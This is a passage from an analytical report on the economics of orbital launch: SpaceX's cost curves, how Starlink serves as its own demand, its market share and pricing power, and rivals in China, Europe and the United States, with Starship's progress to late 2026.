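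The study's costs include building the rocket but exclude research and development, so the curve doesn't show what it took to create each cheaper design. This omission makes new rockets in particular look cheaper than they were. Terzi and Nicoli also filled some gaps with the cost of the nearest rocket in the same family, which would hide differences within families.

The data for recent rockets come from public estimates, which for the Falcon 9 are probably close to the list price. A rough check supports this. If the data put the Falcon 9 at $20 million per flight, or about $870 per kilogram, all other rockets would have to average about $13,000 per kilogram to produce the overall figure of $3,868. At $70 million per flight, the others would need to average only about $6,300, which is more believable. If the data do use a figure near the list price, they miss most of what SpaceX saved through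 reuse, and the true gains within its rocket family were larger than 8% per doubling.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. More launches may have made rockets cheaper, but cheaper rockets also attract more payload. For example, SpaceX would hardly have launched thousands of its own Starlink satellites at $18,500 per kilogram. A simple yearly trend also accounts for nearly as much of the variation in cost as the experience curve does, 74% compared with 79%.

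These doubts matter most for the forecasts. In their central scenario, Terzi and Nicoli expect the average cost to fall to $1,569 per kilogram by 2030 and $273 by 2040, while the capacity launched each year grows by 13.3% annually. If cost fell at the long-run rate of 21.2% per doubling of cumulative capacity, reaching $273 would take 11 doublings, an increase of about 2,200-fold. Their scenario implies roughly a sevenfold increase. They reach $273 by using the much steeper slope since 2010, and their published figures imply that cost will fall by about 60% per doubling. With the long-run slope, the 2040 figure would be around $2,000.

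A test by Terzi and Nicoli gives some support to the steeper slope. When they fitted their model only to data up to 2015, it predicted higher costs for the next ten years than those that followed. Even their most cautious scenario has cost falling 45% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, though it rests on the same recent slope. A decade dominated by one unusually cheap rocket is weak evidence that the next 15 years will go the same way. The forecast depends on another such design arriving and payload moving to it.

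It also concerns cost rather than price. Terzi and Nicoli warn that a near-monopolist has reason to charge more, which would hold back demand and slow the fall in cost. They add that governments wary of relying on one American company may pay extra for their own rockets. Many probably will, since governments with their own rockets have rarely used foreign ones. Most of the savings so far have come from moving payloads to cheaper rockets, which happens less when governments keep theirs on expensive national ones.

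## Starlink: a launch company that became its own largest customer

Most of the payload that moved to the Falcon 9 belonged to SpaceX. In May 2019 the company launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, the low-orbit network through which it sells internet access. By 2025 Starlink accounted for about three quarters of SpaceX's launches, and by October 2026 it had 13.6 million subscribers, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Returns to Profitability With $4.4 Billion Third Quarter* (2026).

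Before Starlink, only states had created this much demand for their own launches. Starlink kept SpaceX's rockets flying and raised the company's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide, but a share that comes from a company's own satellites doesn't necessarily give it control over the prices other customers pay.

### Too few customers for a reusable rocket

In the 2010s there weren't enough payloads to keep a reusable rocket busy. Alain Charmeau, then head of the company that builds Europe's Ariane rockets, said in 2018 that if Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, its factory would build one rocket a year and then stand idle.

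Marcuzzi and Terzi call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since launch rates stayed low because launches were expensive. They think SpaceX escaped it and a smaller European provider didn't because discarding a large, costly rocket wastes more money than discarding a small one. But Europe's Ariane 5 was about as large as the early Falcon 9 and cost more. Europe's low launch rate is probably the better explanation, since Ariane 5 flew at most seven times a year.

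SpaceX had more customers than that, but their number wasn't growing. Almost all of its 21 flights in 2018 were for customers, as were 11 of 13 in 2019 and about 12 of 26 in 2020.

Starlink reduced SpaceX's average cost per launch most when customers were scarce, according to a rough estimate based on cost figures its managers gave in 2020. The figures imply about $15 million for each extra flight and $340 million a year in overhead. In 2020, SpaceX's 12 customer launches would have cost about $43 million each on their own. With 14 Starlink launches sharing the overhead, the average fell to $28 million. By 2025 SpaceX had 43 customer launches, so the same overhead would have come to $8 million per launch without Starlink and $2 million with it.

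SpaceX can also tolerate failures and delays more easily on Starlink launches than on launches for other customers. SpaceX flies its most heavily used boosters mainly on Starlink missions, so a failure would usually destroy its own satellites rather than someone else's. It can also postpone a Starlink launch when another customer needs the launch pad.

Starlink was meant to do more than keep boosters busy. When Musk announced the satellite plan in January 2015, eleven months before SpaceX first landed a booster, he presented it as a way to earn money for settling Mars.

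### How much of SpaceX's traffic is its own

In its registration filing and second-quarter results, SpaceX splits its launches and the mass it launched between customers and itself. A launch counts as a customer's if its main payload belongs to an outside customer. Nearly all the others carry Starlink satellites. The percentages below are calculated from SpaceX's rounded figures.

| Period | Customer launches | SpaceX's own launches | Customer mass (tonnes) | SpaceX's own mass (tonnes) |
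|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 33 | 63 (66%) | 205 | 1,005 (83%) |
| 2024 | 45 | 89 (66%) | 282 | 1,418 (83%) |
| 2025 | 43 | 122 (74%) | 312 | 1,901 (86%) |
| First half of 2026 | 17 | 61 (78%) | 132 | 908 (87%) |

SpaceX's annual launches rose by 69 between 2023 and 2025, and 59 of those additional launches were for itself. Its own payloads made up about 90% of the increase in mass launched. Customer mass still grew by half over those two years, so Starlink does not seem to have crowded customers out. But in the first half of 2026 customer mass was 132 tonnes, down from 163 tonnes a year earlier.

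### Launches at cost

When a Falcon 9 carries a customer's satellite, SpaceX records the fee as revenue in its Space segment and the cost of the flight as an expense. When it carries Starlink satellites, the Space segment receives no fee. SpaceX adds the cost of the launch to the value of the satellites on its balance sheet, much as a factory adds delivery costs to the value of a new machine. Starlink's segment, Connectivity, then expenses that value over the satellites' working lives. If a launch cost $20 million and its satellites lasted five years, Connectivity would record $4 million of launch expense a year.

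The table shows the operating income that SpaceX reports for the two segments, in millions of dollars.

| Segment | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 469 | 2,006 | 4,423 | 2,844 |
| Space | −1 | 21 | −657 | −1,204 |

SpaceX's Space segment makes no profit on three quarters of its launches because it provides them to the Connectivity segment at cost. Connectivity's profit therefore includes the margin that an independent satellite operator would have paid to a launch company. The Space segment also pays to develop Starship, which is meant to launch Starlink satellites too. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX's Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026) does not adjust the segment's loss for the at-cost launches or the Starship spending.

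That margin could be as large as Connectivity's whole profit. If Space had charged Starlink $36 million above cost for each of the 122 launches in 2025, it would have earned $4.4 billion more. Once Starlink had replaced all its satellites at that price and launch rate, Connectivity's yearly costs would have been higher by the same $4.4 billion, an amount equal to its 2025 operating income.

An outside customer paying list price was charged at least that much above cost. The list price was $70 million in 2025, according to Developments Today's *SpaceX Launches 29 More Starlink Satellites as Falcon 9 Prices Climb* (2026), and the highest cost estimate for a Falcon 9 launch was $31 million. An independent Starlink buying 122 launches a year would surely have won a discount, and its revenue is still growing, so it might have made a profit anyway. But how profitable Starlink looks depends heavily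 on what SpaceX charges itself for launches.

Adjusted EBITDA, a popular measure of Starlink's profitability, is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items. It leaves out launch costs because Starlink records them as depreciation. Rubi's *The SpaceX Filing in 18 charts* shows a 63% margin on this measure in 2025 for Connectivity, the segment that includes Starlink. The operating margin, which includes launch costs, was 39%.

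SpaceX's launch and Starlink businesses have each helped fund the other. SpaceX says it funded Starlink from the Space segment's earnings and from investors, who have put more than $9 billion into the two businesses since 2002. By adjusted EBITDA, Space became consistently profitable in 2018 and Connectivity, Starlink's segment, in 2023, although Space lost $556 million in the first half of 2026. In 2025 Connectivity's adjusted EBITDA exceeded its capital spending by $3.0 billion. That nearly covered the $3.2 billion by which Space's fell short, largely because of spending on Starship, SpaceX's next rocket.

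### SpaceX's share without its own satellites

SpaceX carried 82% of the world's mass to orbit in 2025. To see how much of that came from serving others, its own payloads have to come out of both its total and the world's. SpaceX's filing gives 312 tonnes for customers out of 2,213, and all other providers together launched about 490 tonnes by BryceTech's count:

312 / (312 + 490) = 0.39

SpaceX's share falls from 82% to 39%, and the effective number of providers rises from 1.46 to about 3.6. Combining two sources introduces little error here, because BryceTech's total for SpaceX is within 1% of the company's own. By launch count, SpaceX drops to 43 of 203, or 21%, behind China's state-owned CASC with 68.

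The same calculation for the first half of 2026 gives 132 of 465 tonnes, or 28%. SpaceX's customers launched less mass than they had a year earlier, and a few months of unusual deployment schedules can change the figure a lot. Including Starlink, SpaceX's share of mass was still 76%, so the gap between the two measures has widened.

The 39% figure is also flawed, because it excludes SpaceX's captive demand but includes everyone else's. The total includes Chinese state payloads, which no foreign company may carry. CASC was almost certainly the second-largest provider by mass, with roughly 260 tonnes on BryceTech's figures. Without those tonnes, SpaceX's share would be nearly 60%, and excluding Russian state payloads would raise it further. But SpaceX's own 312 tonnes include American government payloads that no foreign rocket could have won, so the open market is smaller than any of these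 totals.

SpaceX's split is also slightly uncertain. The company builds a satellite network called Starshield for the American government and reports the revenue under Connectivity. If it counts those satellites as its own payloads, the customer figure is too low.

Excluding Starlink may go too far. An independent Starlink would have had to buy its launches, and only SpaceX could have flown 122 of them in a year. The same rockets would have carried the same satellites, but the flights would have counted as customer launches. The 82% figure describes who can lift mass to orbit, while 39% is closer to SpaceX's share of business from outside customers.

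### An advantage that feeds itself

Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that reuse, learning and vertical integration (owning both the rockets and the business that uses them) reinforce one another. Reusable rockets made a network of thousands of satellites affordable, and launching that network made reuse economical. Frequent flights bring experience and lower costs, cheaper launches allow more satellites, and revenue from subscribers pays for better rockets. A rival with neither a reusable rocket nor its own satellites falls further behind each year, so the leader ends up with most of the market.

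Starlink's satellites add a barrier outside the rocket business. SpaceX has nearly 10,000 satellites in orbit and plans for 42,000, and these occupy orbits and radio frequencies that later networks would need. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, argues that rivals also cannot gain SpaceX's knowledge without matching its pace. It notes that Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, spent more than $10 billion over a decade to reach orbit once.

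The financial part of the argument fits SpaceX's accounts well, but the part about learning is weaker. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that a rocket family's cost falls by 8% with each doubling of its cumulative payload. At that rate, a rival with an eighth of SpaceX's experience would have costs about 28% higher, all else equal. European governments accepted a premium of up to 25% for their own rockets in 1971, so a gap of that size would not necessarily drive out a state-backed rival. Further practice also can't improve reliability much, because more than 99% of Falcon 9 missions already succeed.

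The design of SpaceX's rocket probably matters more than Starlink. In Su and colleagues' model, SpaceX would have won almost as many American government launches without its other business, mainly because the Falcon 9 was cheap to begin with. Starlink seems to have enlarged an advantage SpaceX already had. A rival with its own satellites could still lose money if its rocket were expensive.

SpaceX's own demand for launches also depends on people paying for internet access. So far they have, but average monthly revenue per subscriber fell from $91 in 2024 to $66 in early 2026 as Starlink added cheaper plans and expanded abroad. The number of subscribers doubled in the year to March, which more than made up for the fall.

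SpaceX now hopes to create more demand for launches with data centres in orbit, and expects to give them a significant part of its launch capacity. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts the AI business's revenue at $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Boucher puts the whole company's at $14.6 billion. The AI revenue comes from software, advertising and computers on the ground. SpaceX warns that orbital computing involves unproven technology and may never be commercially viable.

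### Whether launch is a natural monopoly

Some economists go further and suggest that space transport could be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Marcuzzi and Terzi mention the idea, citing Weinzierl and Rosseau (2025), but do not test it. For any way of dividing output between two firms, the condition is:

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

C is the total cost of a given number of launches, and q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of launches each firm would make. A high market share does not prove that the condition holds, because a firm can also win a high share with a better product or captive demand.

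With a fixed yearly cost and a constant cost for each extra flight, the condition always holds, because two providers pay the fixed cost twice. The size of this duplicated cost is what matters. The table uses the same rough Falcon 9 figures as before, $340 million a year in overhead and $15 million for each extra flight, and assumes both providers have equally good rockets.

| Launches a year | Cost with one provider | Cost with two providers | Extra cost |
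|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $640 million | $980 million | 53% |
| 43 | $985 million | $1,325 million | 35% |
| 165 | $2,815 million | $3,155 million | 12% |

A second launch provider adds heavily to the total cost of 20 launches a year, roughly SpaceX's rate in 2017 and 2018, but only about an eighth to the cost of 165. A larger market therefore weakens the case for a natural monopoly. But Starlink enlarged the market without opening the extra launches to rivals, so a competitor to SpaceX today has to spread its fixed costs over the remaining launches.

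Including development costs strengthens the case. Spreading Blue Origin's $10 billion over ten years adds $1 billion a year, which would raise the extra cost at 165 launches from 12% to 48%. The 48% figure matters to someone deciding whether to start a rocket programme. Once a rival has spent the money, closing the rival down doesn't recover it, so 12% is the better guide.

The formula also leaves out the value of having a backup provider. In October 2026 the Space Force moved six national security launches to SpaceX while ULA's Vulcan was out of service, SatNews reported. If SpaceX had been the only provider and its Falcon 9 had been out of service, the military would have had nowhere to move them. Launch has some features of a natural monopoly, especially when demand is low, but the evidence does not show that a market of today's size has room for only one efficient provider.

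### Power over price

SpaceX clearly has some pricing power, meaning it can charge well above its costs without losing its customers. Developments Today gives a Falcon 9 list price of $67 million in 2022, $70 million in 2025 and $74 million in 2026. SpaceX raised the price while reuse was cutting its costs, which would have been difficult if it had several equally cheap rivals.

SpaceX has not used Starlink's growth to raise prices sharply, though. The increase since 2022 is about 10%, roughly in line with American inflation.

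Revenue per customer launch appears to have risen in 2026. Launch services brought in $978 million in the first half, or $58 million per customer launch, compared with $50 million a year earlier. Neither figure is a true average price, because SpaceX earns the revenue from some customer launches under other contracts. SpaceX attributes the second-quarter increase in Space revenue to more large launches and a favourable change in the mix of customers, which could explain the higher revenue per launch without any rise in prices.

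A launch company that competes with its customers could also harm them by refusing to fly their satellites. There is no well-documented case of SpaceX doing this. In 2022, the satellite operator OneWeb lost access to Russian rockets because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Within weeks, SpaceX agreed to launch OneWeb's satellites, although OneWeb, like Starlink, sells internet access from low orbit.

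Amazon is a stronger test because it is building a network to compete directly with Starlink. In 2022 it booked up to 83 launches from Arianespace, Blue Origin and ULA, all on new rockets that then fell behind schedule. In December 2023 it also bought three Falcon 9 launches from SpaceX, which flew all three in 2025.

A rival that buys launches from SpaceX can still be at a disadvantage to Starlink. Amazon planned an initial network of 3,236 satellites, and each of its Falcon 9 flights carried 24. At that rate, the whole network would take 135 flights, costing about $9.5 billion at the 2025 list price. Starlink could fly as many times for $3.8 billion, at the full cost of $28 million a flight SpaceX's manager gave in 2020. Amazon would probably negotiate a lower price, but SpaceX would profit from each launch whether or not Amazon's network succeeded.

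SpaceX may also be able to bargain for things other than money. In March 2022 it agreed to launch satellites for OneWeb, which had just lost its rockets and so was in a poor position to argue with SpaceX. Three months later, the two companies told the American communications regulator that they had settled a dispute over radio frequencies. The terms of the launch contract are secret, so the timing may be a coincidence.

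Kasaboski and colleagues conclude that customers are becoming more dependent on SpaceX and that barriers to competition are rising. The evidence on prices and sales to rivals fits a milder version of that view, in which SpaceX can keep most of its cost savings but has not yet behaved like a company whose customers have no alternative.

### The East India Company comparison

The American government may be the customer most exposed to SpaceX. In June 2025, during a public quarrel, President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Musk threatened to retire the Dragon capsule that carries American crews to the space station. Musk soon withdrew the threat. SpaceX would have lost a lot of business, but the United States had no other working spacecraft of its own to take astronauts to the station.

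Marcuzzi and Terzi compare this dependence with Britain's on the East India Company, which received its royal charter in 1600 and came to govern much of India. Britain was reluctant to restrain a company that helped it compete with the Dutch and the French, and Marcuzzi and Terzi think rivalry with China gives the United States the same problem with SpaceX. Generations of dependence on the Company made reform difficult, and Parliament did not end its monopoly of trade with India until 1813.

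The comparison is more useful for thinking about politics than about market structure. The Company's monopoly came from a charter that kept other British traders out, while any American firm may apply for a launch licence. SpaceX also governs no conquered population, as Marcuzzi and Terzi acknowledge. They recommend that governments use their buying power to keep other launch providers in business, even if this costs more in the short term. The American government can do this without taking anything away from SpaceX, as long as some of those providers can build a good enough rocket.

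## Who still competes: China, Europe, American rivals and Starship

For almost ten years, SpaceX was the only company that could launch a satellite and land the booster. Blue Origin landed one in November 2025, and two Chinese rocket builders had done the same by August 2026. Rivals can therefore copy the technique that made the Falcon 9 cheap to fly. Few depend on it yet, because most stay in business for reasons that have little to do with launch costs.

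### Testing the ten-year lead

SpaceX claims in its registration filing that landing a Falcon 9 in 2015 gave it "at least a 10-year lead over the industry". This is easy to check against the dates of each rival's first landing and first reflight.

| Rocket | First booster landing | Years after Falcon 9 | First reflight | Years after Falcon 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 (SpaceX) | 21 December 2015 | – | 30 March 2017 | – |
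| New Glenn (Blue Origin) | 13 November 2025 | 9.9 | April 2026 | 9.1 |
| Long March 10B (CASC) | 10 July 2026 | 10.6 | planned by the end of 2026 | up to 9.8, if on time |
| Zhuque-3 (LandSpace) | 19 August 2026 | 10.7 | planned, no date given | – |

Blue Origin landed its booster about five weeks before the ten years were up, so the claim was slightly wrong when SpaceX filed it in June 2026. The claim holds for both Chinese rockets. Reflight is a better test than landing, because a booster saves money only when it flies again. By that measure, Blue Origin was about nine years behind SpaceX. The table leaves out Rocket Lab, which has recovered Electron boosters from the sea but never reflown a whole one.

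Later companies needed far fewer flights to land a booster. The Falcon 9 first landed on its twentieth flight, New Glenn and the Zhuque-3 on their second, and the Long March 10B on its first. SpaceX then took 15 months to refly a booster, and Blue Origin took five. CASC, China's main state-owned rocket builder, planned to refly one in under six months.

Some of this is probably spillover, where what one firm learns also helps its rivals. SpaceX had to find out whether a booster could survive the return, and it started with a rocket it was already selling as expendable. Its rivals knew a booster could survive and designed for recovery from the start. The Zhuque-3 has nine booster engines, like the Falcon 9, and a stainless steel body and methane fuel, like Starship. But three rockets are a small sample, and an early success can be luck.

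SpaceX's lead looks much longer when measured by experience reusing boosters. By the end of March 2026 it had made more than 540 launches with used boosters, while its rivals had made none. Blue Origin has since reflown a booster once, which puts it roughly where SpaceX was in the spring of 2017.

China's lag behind SpaceX looks much shorter when measured by launch rate. CASC made 68 launches in 2025, more than the 61 SpaceX made in 2022, and it did so with expendable rockets. A state willing to pay for a new rocket each time can launch often without reuse, but it gives up payload. CASC's flights carried about 4 tonnes each on average in 2025, compared with 13.5 tonnes for SpaceX's.

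### China's closed market

China made more than 90 orbital launches in 2025, its highest total so far. CASC made about three quarters of them. Because China's private companies mostly fly small rockets, CASC still holds about 93% of its home market, close to SpaceX's 94% in the United States. One provider therefore carries nearly everything in each of the two largest launching countries, and neither provider can sell to the other's government.

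In the second quarter of 2026 China launched 26 times and American companies 47 times, according to BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* (2026). The second-largest provider by mass, almost certainly CASC, carried 86 tonnes, or 12% of the world total. CASC's share in 2025 was a little under 10%.

Two planned satellite networks could greatly raise that figure. Guowang, owned by a state company, would have about 13,000 satellites, and Qianfan, backed by the city of Shanghai, up to about 15,000. At the start of 2026 each had fewer than 200 in orbit. Chinese rockets have mostly carried up to ten Guowang satellites or 18 Qianfan satellites per flight. With those loads, the two networks would need more than 2,100 launches, which would take CASC about 30 years at its 2025 launch rate even if it launched nothing else.

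China has until 2032 to put half of its Guowang satellite network in orbit. International radio rules give the operator of a large network 12 years from its first filing to reach that point, and China filed for Guowang in 2020. An operator that misses the deadline has to scale back its plans. Networks like Guowang give Chinese rocket builders the same reason to develop reusable rockets that Starlink gave SpaceX, though the demand comes from state-backed customers rather than from the rocket company itself.

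The main attempts to bring back a booster have gone as follows.

| Date | Rocket | Builder | What happened to the booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | crashed; the upper stage reached orbit |
| 23 December 2025 | Long March 12A | CASC | lost during its return; the upper stage reached orbit |
| 11 February 2026 | Long March 10 test stage | CASC | controlled splashdown after a low-altitude test flight |
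| 10 July 2026 | Long March 10B | CASC | caught in a net at sea |
| 19 August 2026 | Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | landed on legs in Gansu Province |

Scripps News' *China advances reusable rocket program with successful booster recovery* (2026) also reports several failures in the months before July, so China went from its first serious attempts to two successes in under nine months.

In the July recovery, a net system on a ship caught the booster as it flew down, a method nobody had tried on an orbital rocket. *长征十号乙火箭首飞成功，回收成功！* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026) describes the last phase as a "quasi-hover", in which the booster's computer keeps recalculating the best path down. Hovering, which a Falcon 9 booster can't do, allows more time for corrections but burns propellant. Replacing landing legs with a net on the ship saves weight.

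The Long March 10B can lift 16 tonnes to low Earth orbit when CASC recovers the booster, according to Xinhua's *China achieves first-ever controlled rocket recovery in Long March-10B maiden flight* (2026). The heaviest loads a Falcon 9 has carried with booster recovery are about 17.5 tonnes, so the two rockets can lift similar loads. Wall's *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (2026) reports the plan to refly the Long March booster by the end of the year.

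After its December crash, LandSpace, a private company, lit fewer engines for the landing, strengthened the booster against heat and stress, and added software that predicts where the booster will come down. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) puts the booster at about 70% of the cost of a rocket and propellant at 1% to 3%. If LandSpace flew each booster ten times, the booster's cost per flight would fall to 7% of the cost of a new rocket, and the total to about 37%, before refurbishment and fixed costs. Nobody knows yet what refurbishment will cost, because LandSpace first has to inspect the recovered booster and fly it again.

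The satellite on that August flight came from a LandSpace affiliate, which plans its own network of about 10,000 satellites. LandSpace seems to be copying SpaceX's business as well as its rocket. But it has far less money, and would have to compete for radio frequencies and customers with two networks that the Chinese state favours.

For now, reusable Chinese rockets matter more inside China than outside it. American export rules have kept most Western satellites off Chinese rockets since 1999, and cheaper launches would not change that. A reusable Zhuque-3 would take few launches from SpaceX, but it could take some from CASC, which would make the Chinese market less concentrated.

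### The American second source

Blue Origin's New Glenn is the rocket most likely to compete with SpaceX directly. It is designed to land its booster after lifting about 45 tonnes to LEO, two and a half times as much as a Falcon 9. It first reached orbit in January 2025 but lost its booster. Its second flight, that November, sent two NASA spacecraft towards Mars, and the booster landed at sea. In April 2026 the same booster flew and landed again, but the upper stage left a customer's communications satellite in an orbit too low to be useful.

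On 28 May 2026 a New Glenn exploded during a test firing on the ground, destroying the rocket and damaging Blue Origin's only working launch pad for it, as Tech Times' *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) reported. A month later the company announced a plan to rebuild the pad and use a new method of assembling rockets, partly horizontal and partly vertical, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). It hoped to fly before the end of the year. The target is now January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). Washenko (2026), in *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*, attributes the latest delay to slow repairs.

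SpaceX had a very similar accident in September 2016, when a Falcon 9 blew up on its Florida pad before a test firing. SpaceX resumed flights four and a half months later from a second pad in California. Blue Origin will need at least seven months because it had nowhere else to launch from. A large provider recovers faster from an accident partly because it has spare pads and rockets, and this advantage doesn't show up in the cost of a flight.

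The US Space Force pays to have more than one provider. For its most demanding missions, it runs a competition every few years and divides the work among the companies by rank. In April 2025 it divided 54 missions that it will order over five years. The third-placed company gets seven, and the first and second split the other 47, 60% to 40%.

| Company | Missions | Expected value | Average per mission |
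|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 28 | $5.9 billion | $212 million |
| ULA | 19 | $5.4 billion | $282 million |
| Blue Origin | 7 | $2.4 billion | $341 million |

At SpaceX's average, all 54 missions would cost about $11.4 billion instead of $13.7 billion. The difference of around $2.3 billion, or 20%, is a rough estimate of what the Space Force will pay to have three providers. Part of it must reflect harder missions and support costs, because the averages aren't prices for identical launches. But the first orders under these contracts, in October 2025, show a similar gap. SpaceX received $714 million for five missions and ULA $428 million for two, so ULA's average per mission was about 50% higher.

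The spending has not yet made the military much less dependent on SpaceX. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 national security missions on medium and heavy rockets in 2025, although it holds only 52% of the missions in the new contracts. The main reason is trouble with ULA's Vulcan rocket. A solid-fuel side booster lost a nozzle on Vulcan's second flight, in October 2024, and another malfunctioned on the fourth, in February 2026. The rocket reached orbit both times, but the Space Force stopped using it while engineers looked for the cause. New Glenn was also grounded, so only SpaceX could take the six launches the military moved off Vulcan in October 2026.

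SpaceX also flew all five of NASA's crew and cargo missions to the space station in 2025. One of them carried the cargo ship of a competitor, Northrop Grumman, whose own rocket had relied on Russian engines and a Ukrainian booster.

Amazon supports more launch providers than the Space Force does. In 2022 it booked 83 launches for its satellite network, about 50% more than the Space Force's 54. Up to 38 were from ULA on the Vulcan, up to 27 from Blue Origin and 18 from Arianespace. Delays to all three rockets have since pushed Amazon back to SpaceX, even though its network will compete with Starlink. SpaceX flew three missions for Amazon in 2025, and *SpaceX年底發射排程滿檔 星艦第16次試飛預計12月中旬登場* (林, 2026) lists another among SpaceX's launches for December 2026.

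Rocket Lab has depended less than SpaceX's other American rivals on being a second source. In 2025 its small Electron rocket flew more often than any Western rocket except the Falcon 9. An Electron launch costs about $8 million and carries up to 300 kg. That is about $27,000 per kilogram, more than six times the Falcon 9's list price per kilogram for a full load. Customers pay this because the whole launch is cheap and they can choose the date and orbit, which they cannot do on a shared Falcon 9.

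Rocket Lab's next rocket, the Neutron, would compete with SpaceX more directly. The company designed it to carry 13 tonnes with a reusable booster and has talked of a price of $50 million to $55 million, or about $4,000 per kilogram, which is roughly the Falcon 9's list price. Rocket Lab originally planned to launch the Neutron in 2024. In January 2026 a booster tank burst in a pressure test, and the company moved the first launch to the last quarter of the year at the earliest. Even if the Neutron matches SpaceX's price, SpaceX could cut its own, since one more Falcon 9 flight probably costs it well under half of what it charges.

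### Europe after Soyuz

European providers lost ground to SpaceX mainly because they had no rockets to offer. For a decade Arianespace had sold flights on three rockets: the large Ariane 5, the small Vega and the Russian Soyuz, which it launched from French Guiana. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine and the European Union imposed sanctions, Russia withdrew its staff from the site, leaving Europe without a medium-sized rocket. That December the second flight of Vega-C, an improved Vega, failed, and the rocket did not fly again for two years. The last Ariane 5 flew in July 2023.

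Its successor, the Ariane 6, was due to fly in 2020 but first launched on 9 July 2024, leaving Europe without a large rocket of its own for a year. Even during the gap, European agencies went abroad only for launches Europe couldn't provide itself, buying Falcon 9 launches for a space telescope, an Earth observation satellite and four Galileo navigation satellites.

The Ariane 6 flew four times in 2025. Arianespace hoped to roughly double that in 2026 and eventually reach nine or ten flights a year, a number SpaceX's Falcon 9 completes in about three weeks. The Ariane 6 is expendable because Europe launches too rarely for reuse to save money. No European company or agency has landed an orbital booster.

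Public money covers the difference. In November 2023 European governments agreed to subsidise the Ariane 6 by up to €340 million a year and to reserve at least four of its flights each year for their own satellites. In return, the manufacturers promised to cut their costs by 11%. The full subsidy would come to about €38 million per flight at nine flights a year, or €85 million at four, which is more than SpaceX charges for a Falcon 9 launch.

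Europe is also paying for new entrants. In November 2025 ESA's member states pledged about €900 million to the European Launcher Challenge, through which the agency buys launches from private companies and co-funds larger rockets. ESA had shortlisted five firms, including Germany's Isar Aerospace, whose Spectrum rocket reached orbit in September 2026. The scheme resembles the NASA contracts that helped SpaceX survive 2008, but ESA is dividing a smaller market among more firms. Member states also tend to back domestic companies, which makes it harder to concentrate the money on the best rocket.

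Russian rockets carried a large part of the world's commercial satellites in the 2000s. They were already losing customers to the Falcon 9 before the war in Ukraine, after a series of Proton failures, and the invasion ended what was left of their Western business. Russia made 25 orbital launches in 2021 and 17 in 2025, nearly all for itself. It made four in the second quarter of 2026.

SpaceX gained customers from this without having to win them on price. OneWeb, for example, had launched most of its satellites on Soyuz rockets before it turned to SpaceX and India in 2022. Its European owner, Eutelsat, still uses SpaceX, with 32 new satellites due to fly on a Falcon 9 in early December 2026, according to 林. Part of SpaceX's growth since 2022 therefore came from Russia's political isolation, which nobody could have predicted by studying rocket costs.

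### Starship moves the target

While its rivals learn to recover boosters, SpaceX is trying to recover the whole rocket. Starship consists of a booster called Super Heavy, with 33 engines, and an upper stage that is also a spacecraft. Both are meant to fly back to the launch site and be caught by two mechanical arms on the tower. SpaceX first caught a Super Heavy in October 2024, more than a year before any rival landed a booster.

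Starship had flown 15 times by early December 2026. The first 13 flights were suborbital tests, according to Spaceflight Now's *Starship returns to Earth; rocket splashes down north of Hawaii* (2026). Several of the early ones ended in explosions. The thirteenth, in July 2026, went mostly to plan, although the booster hit the water hard, according to Spaceflight Now's *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight* (2026).

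Starship's fourteenth flight, on 28 September, was the first to reach orbit and the first to deliver a working payload (Wall, 2026, *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*). It released 26 of the new Starlink V3 satellites. Flight 15 released another 26 on 13 November. About 22 and a half hours after launch, its upper stage returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it (Xinhua, 2026, *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower*). SpaceX had meant to catch the booster too but diverted it to the sea.

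Starship has delivered payloads twice. SpaceX kept to the schedule in its filing, where it planned a first delivery in the second half of 2026. Every satellite Starship has delivered so far has been SpaceX's own. The table compares the company's aims with what it has done.

| | SpaceX's aim | Achieved by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload per flight | 100 tonnes | about 52 tonnes |
| Starlink V3 satellites per flight | up to 60 | 26 |
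| Booster | recovery and rapid reflight | three of the first version caught, two reflown; none of the current version caught |
| Upper stage | recovery and rapid reflight | one caught, none reflown |
| Cost of reaching orbit | at least 99% below the historical average | not known |

The booster figures come from Dinner (2026), *SpaceX launches Starship on ambitious 22-hour Flight 15 test*. The payload figure for the September flight comes from the tracking service Flight Atlas.

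SpaceX expects a Starship carrying 60 of the new Starlink satellites to add twenty times as much internet capacity as one Falcon 9 launch, so a half-loaded Starship carrying 26 should add nearly nine times as much. Dinner cites a company estimate of ten times. To match the roughly 1,900 tonnes SpaceX launched for itself in 2025, Starship would need 37 flights at 52 tonnes each or 19 at full capacity. It had made four flights in 2026 by early December.

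Starship's next flight will mostly repeat Flight 15. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant*, reports that SpaceX had planned to make it the first Starship launch from Florida. It will probably leave from Texas instead, using a new booster and a new upper stage, and the first Florida launch may not happen until February. 林 gives 16 December as the earliest date for the next flight, with 26 more satellites on board. Until SpaceX reflies an upper stage, nobody will know how much work the heat shield needs between flights. Heat shield refurbishment was one of the costs that made the Shuttle uneconomical.

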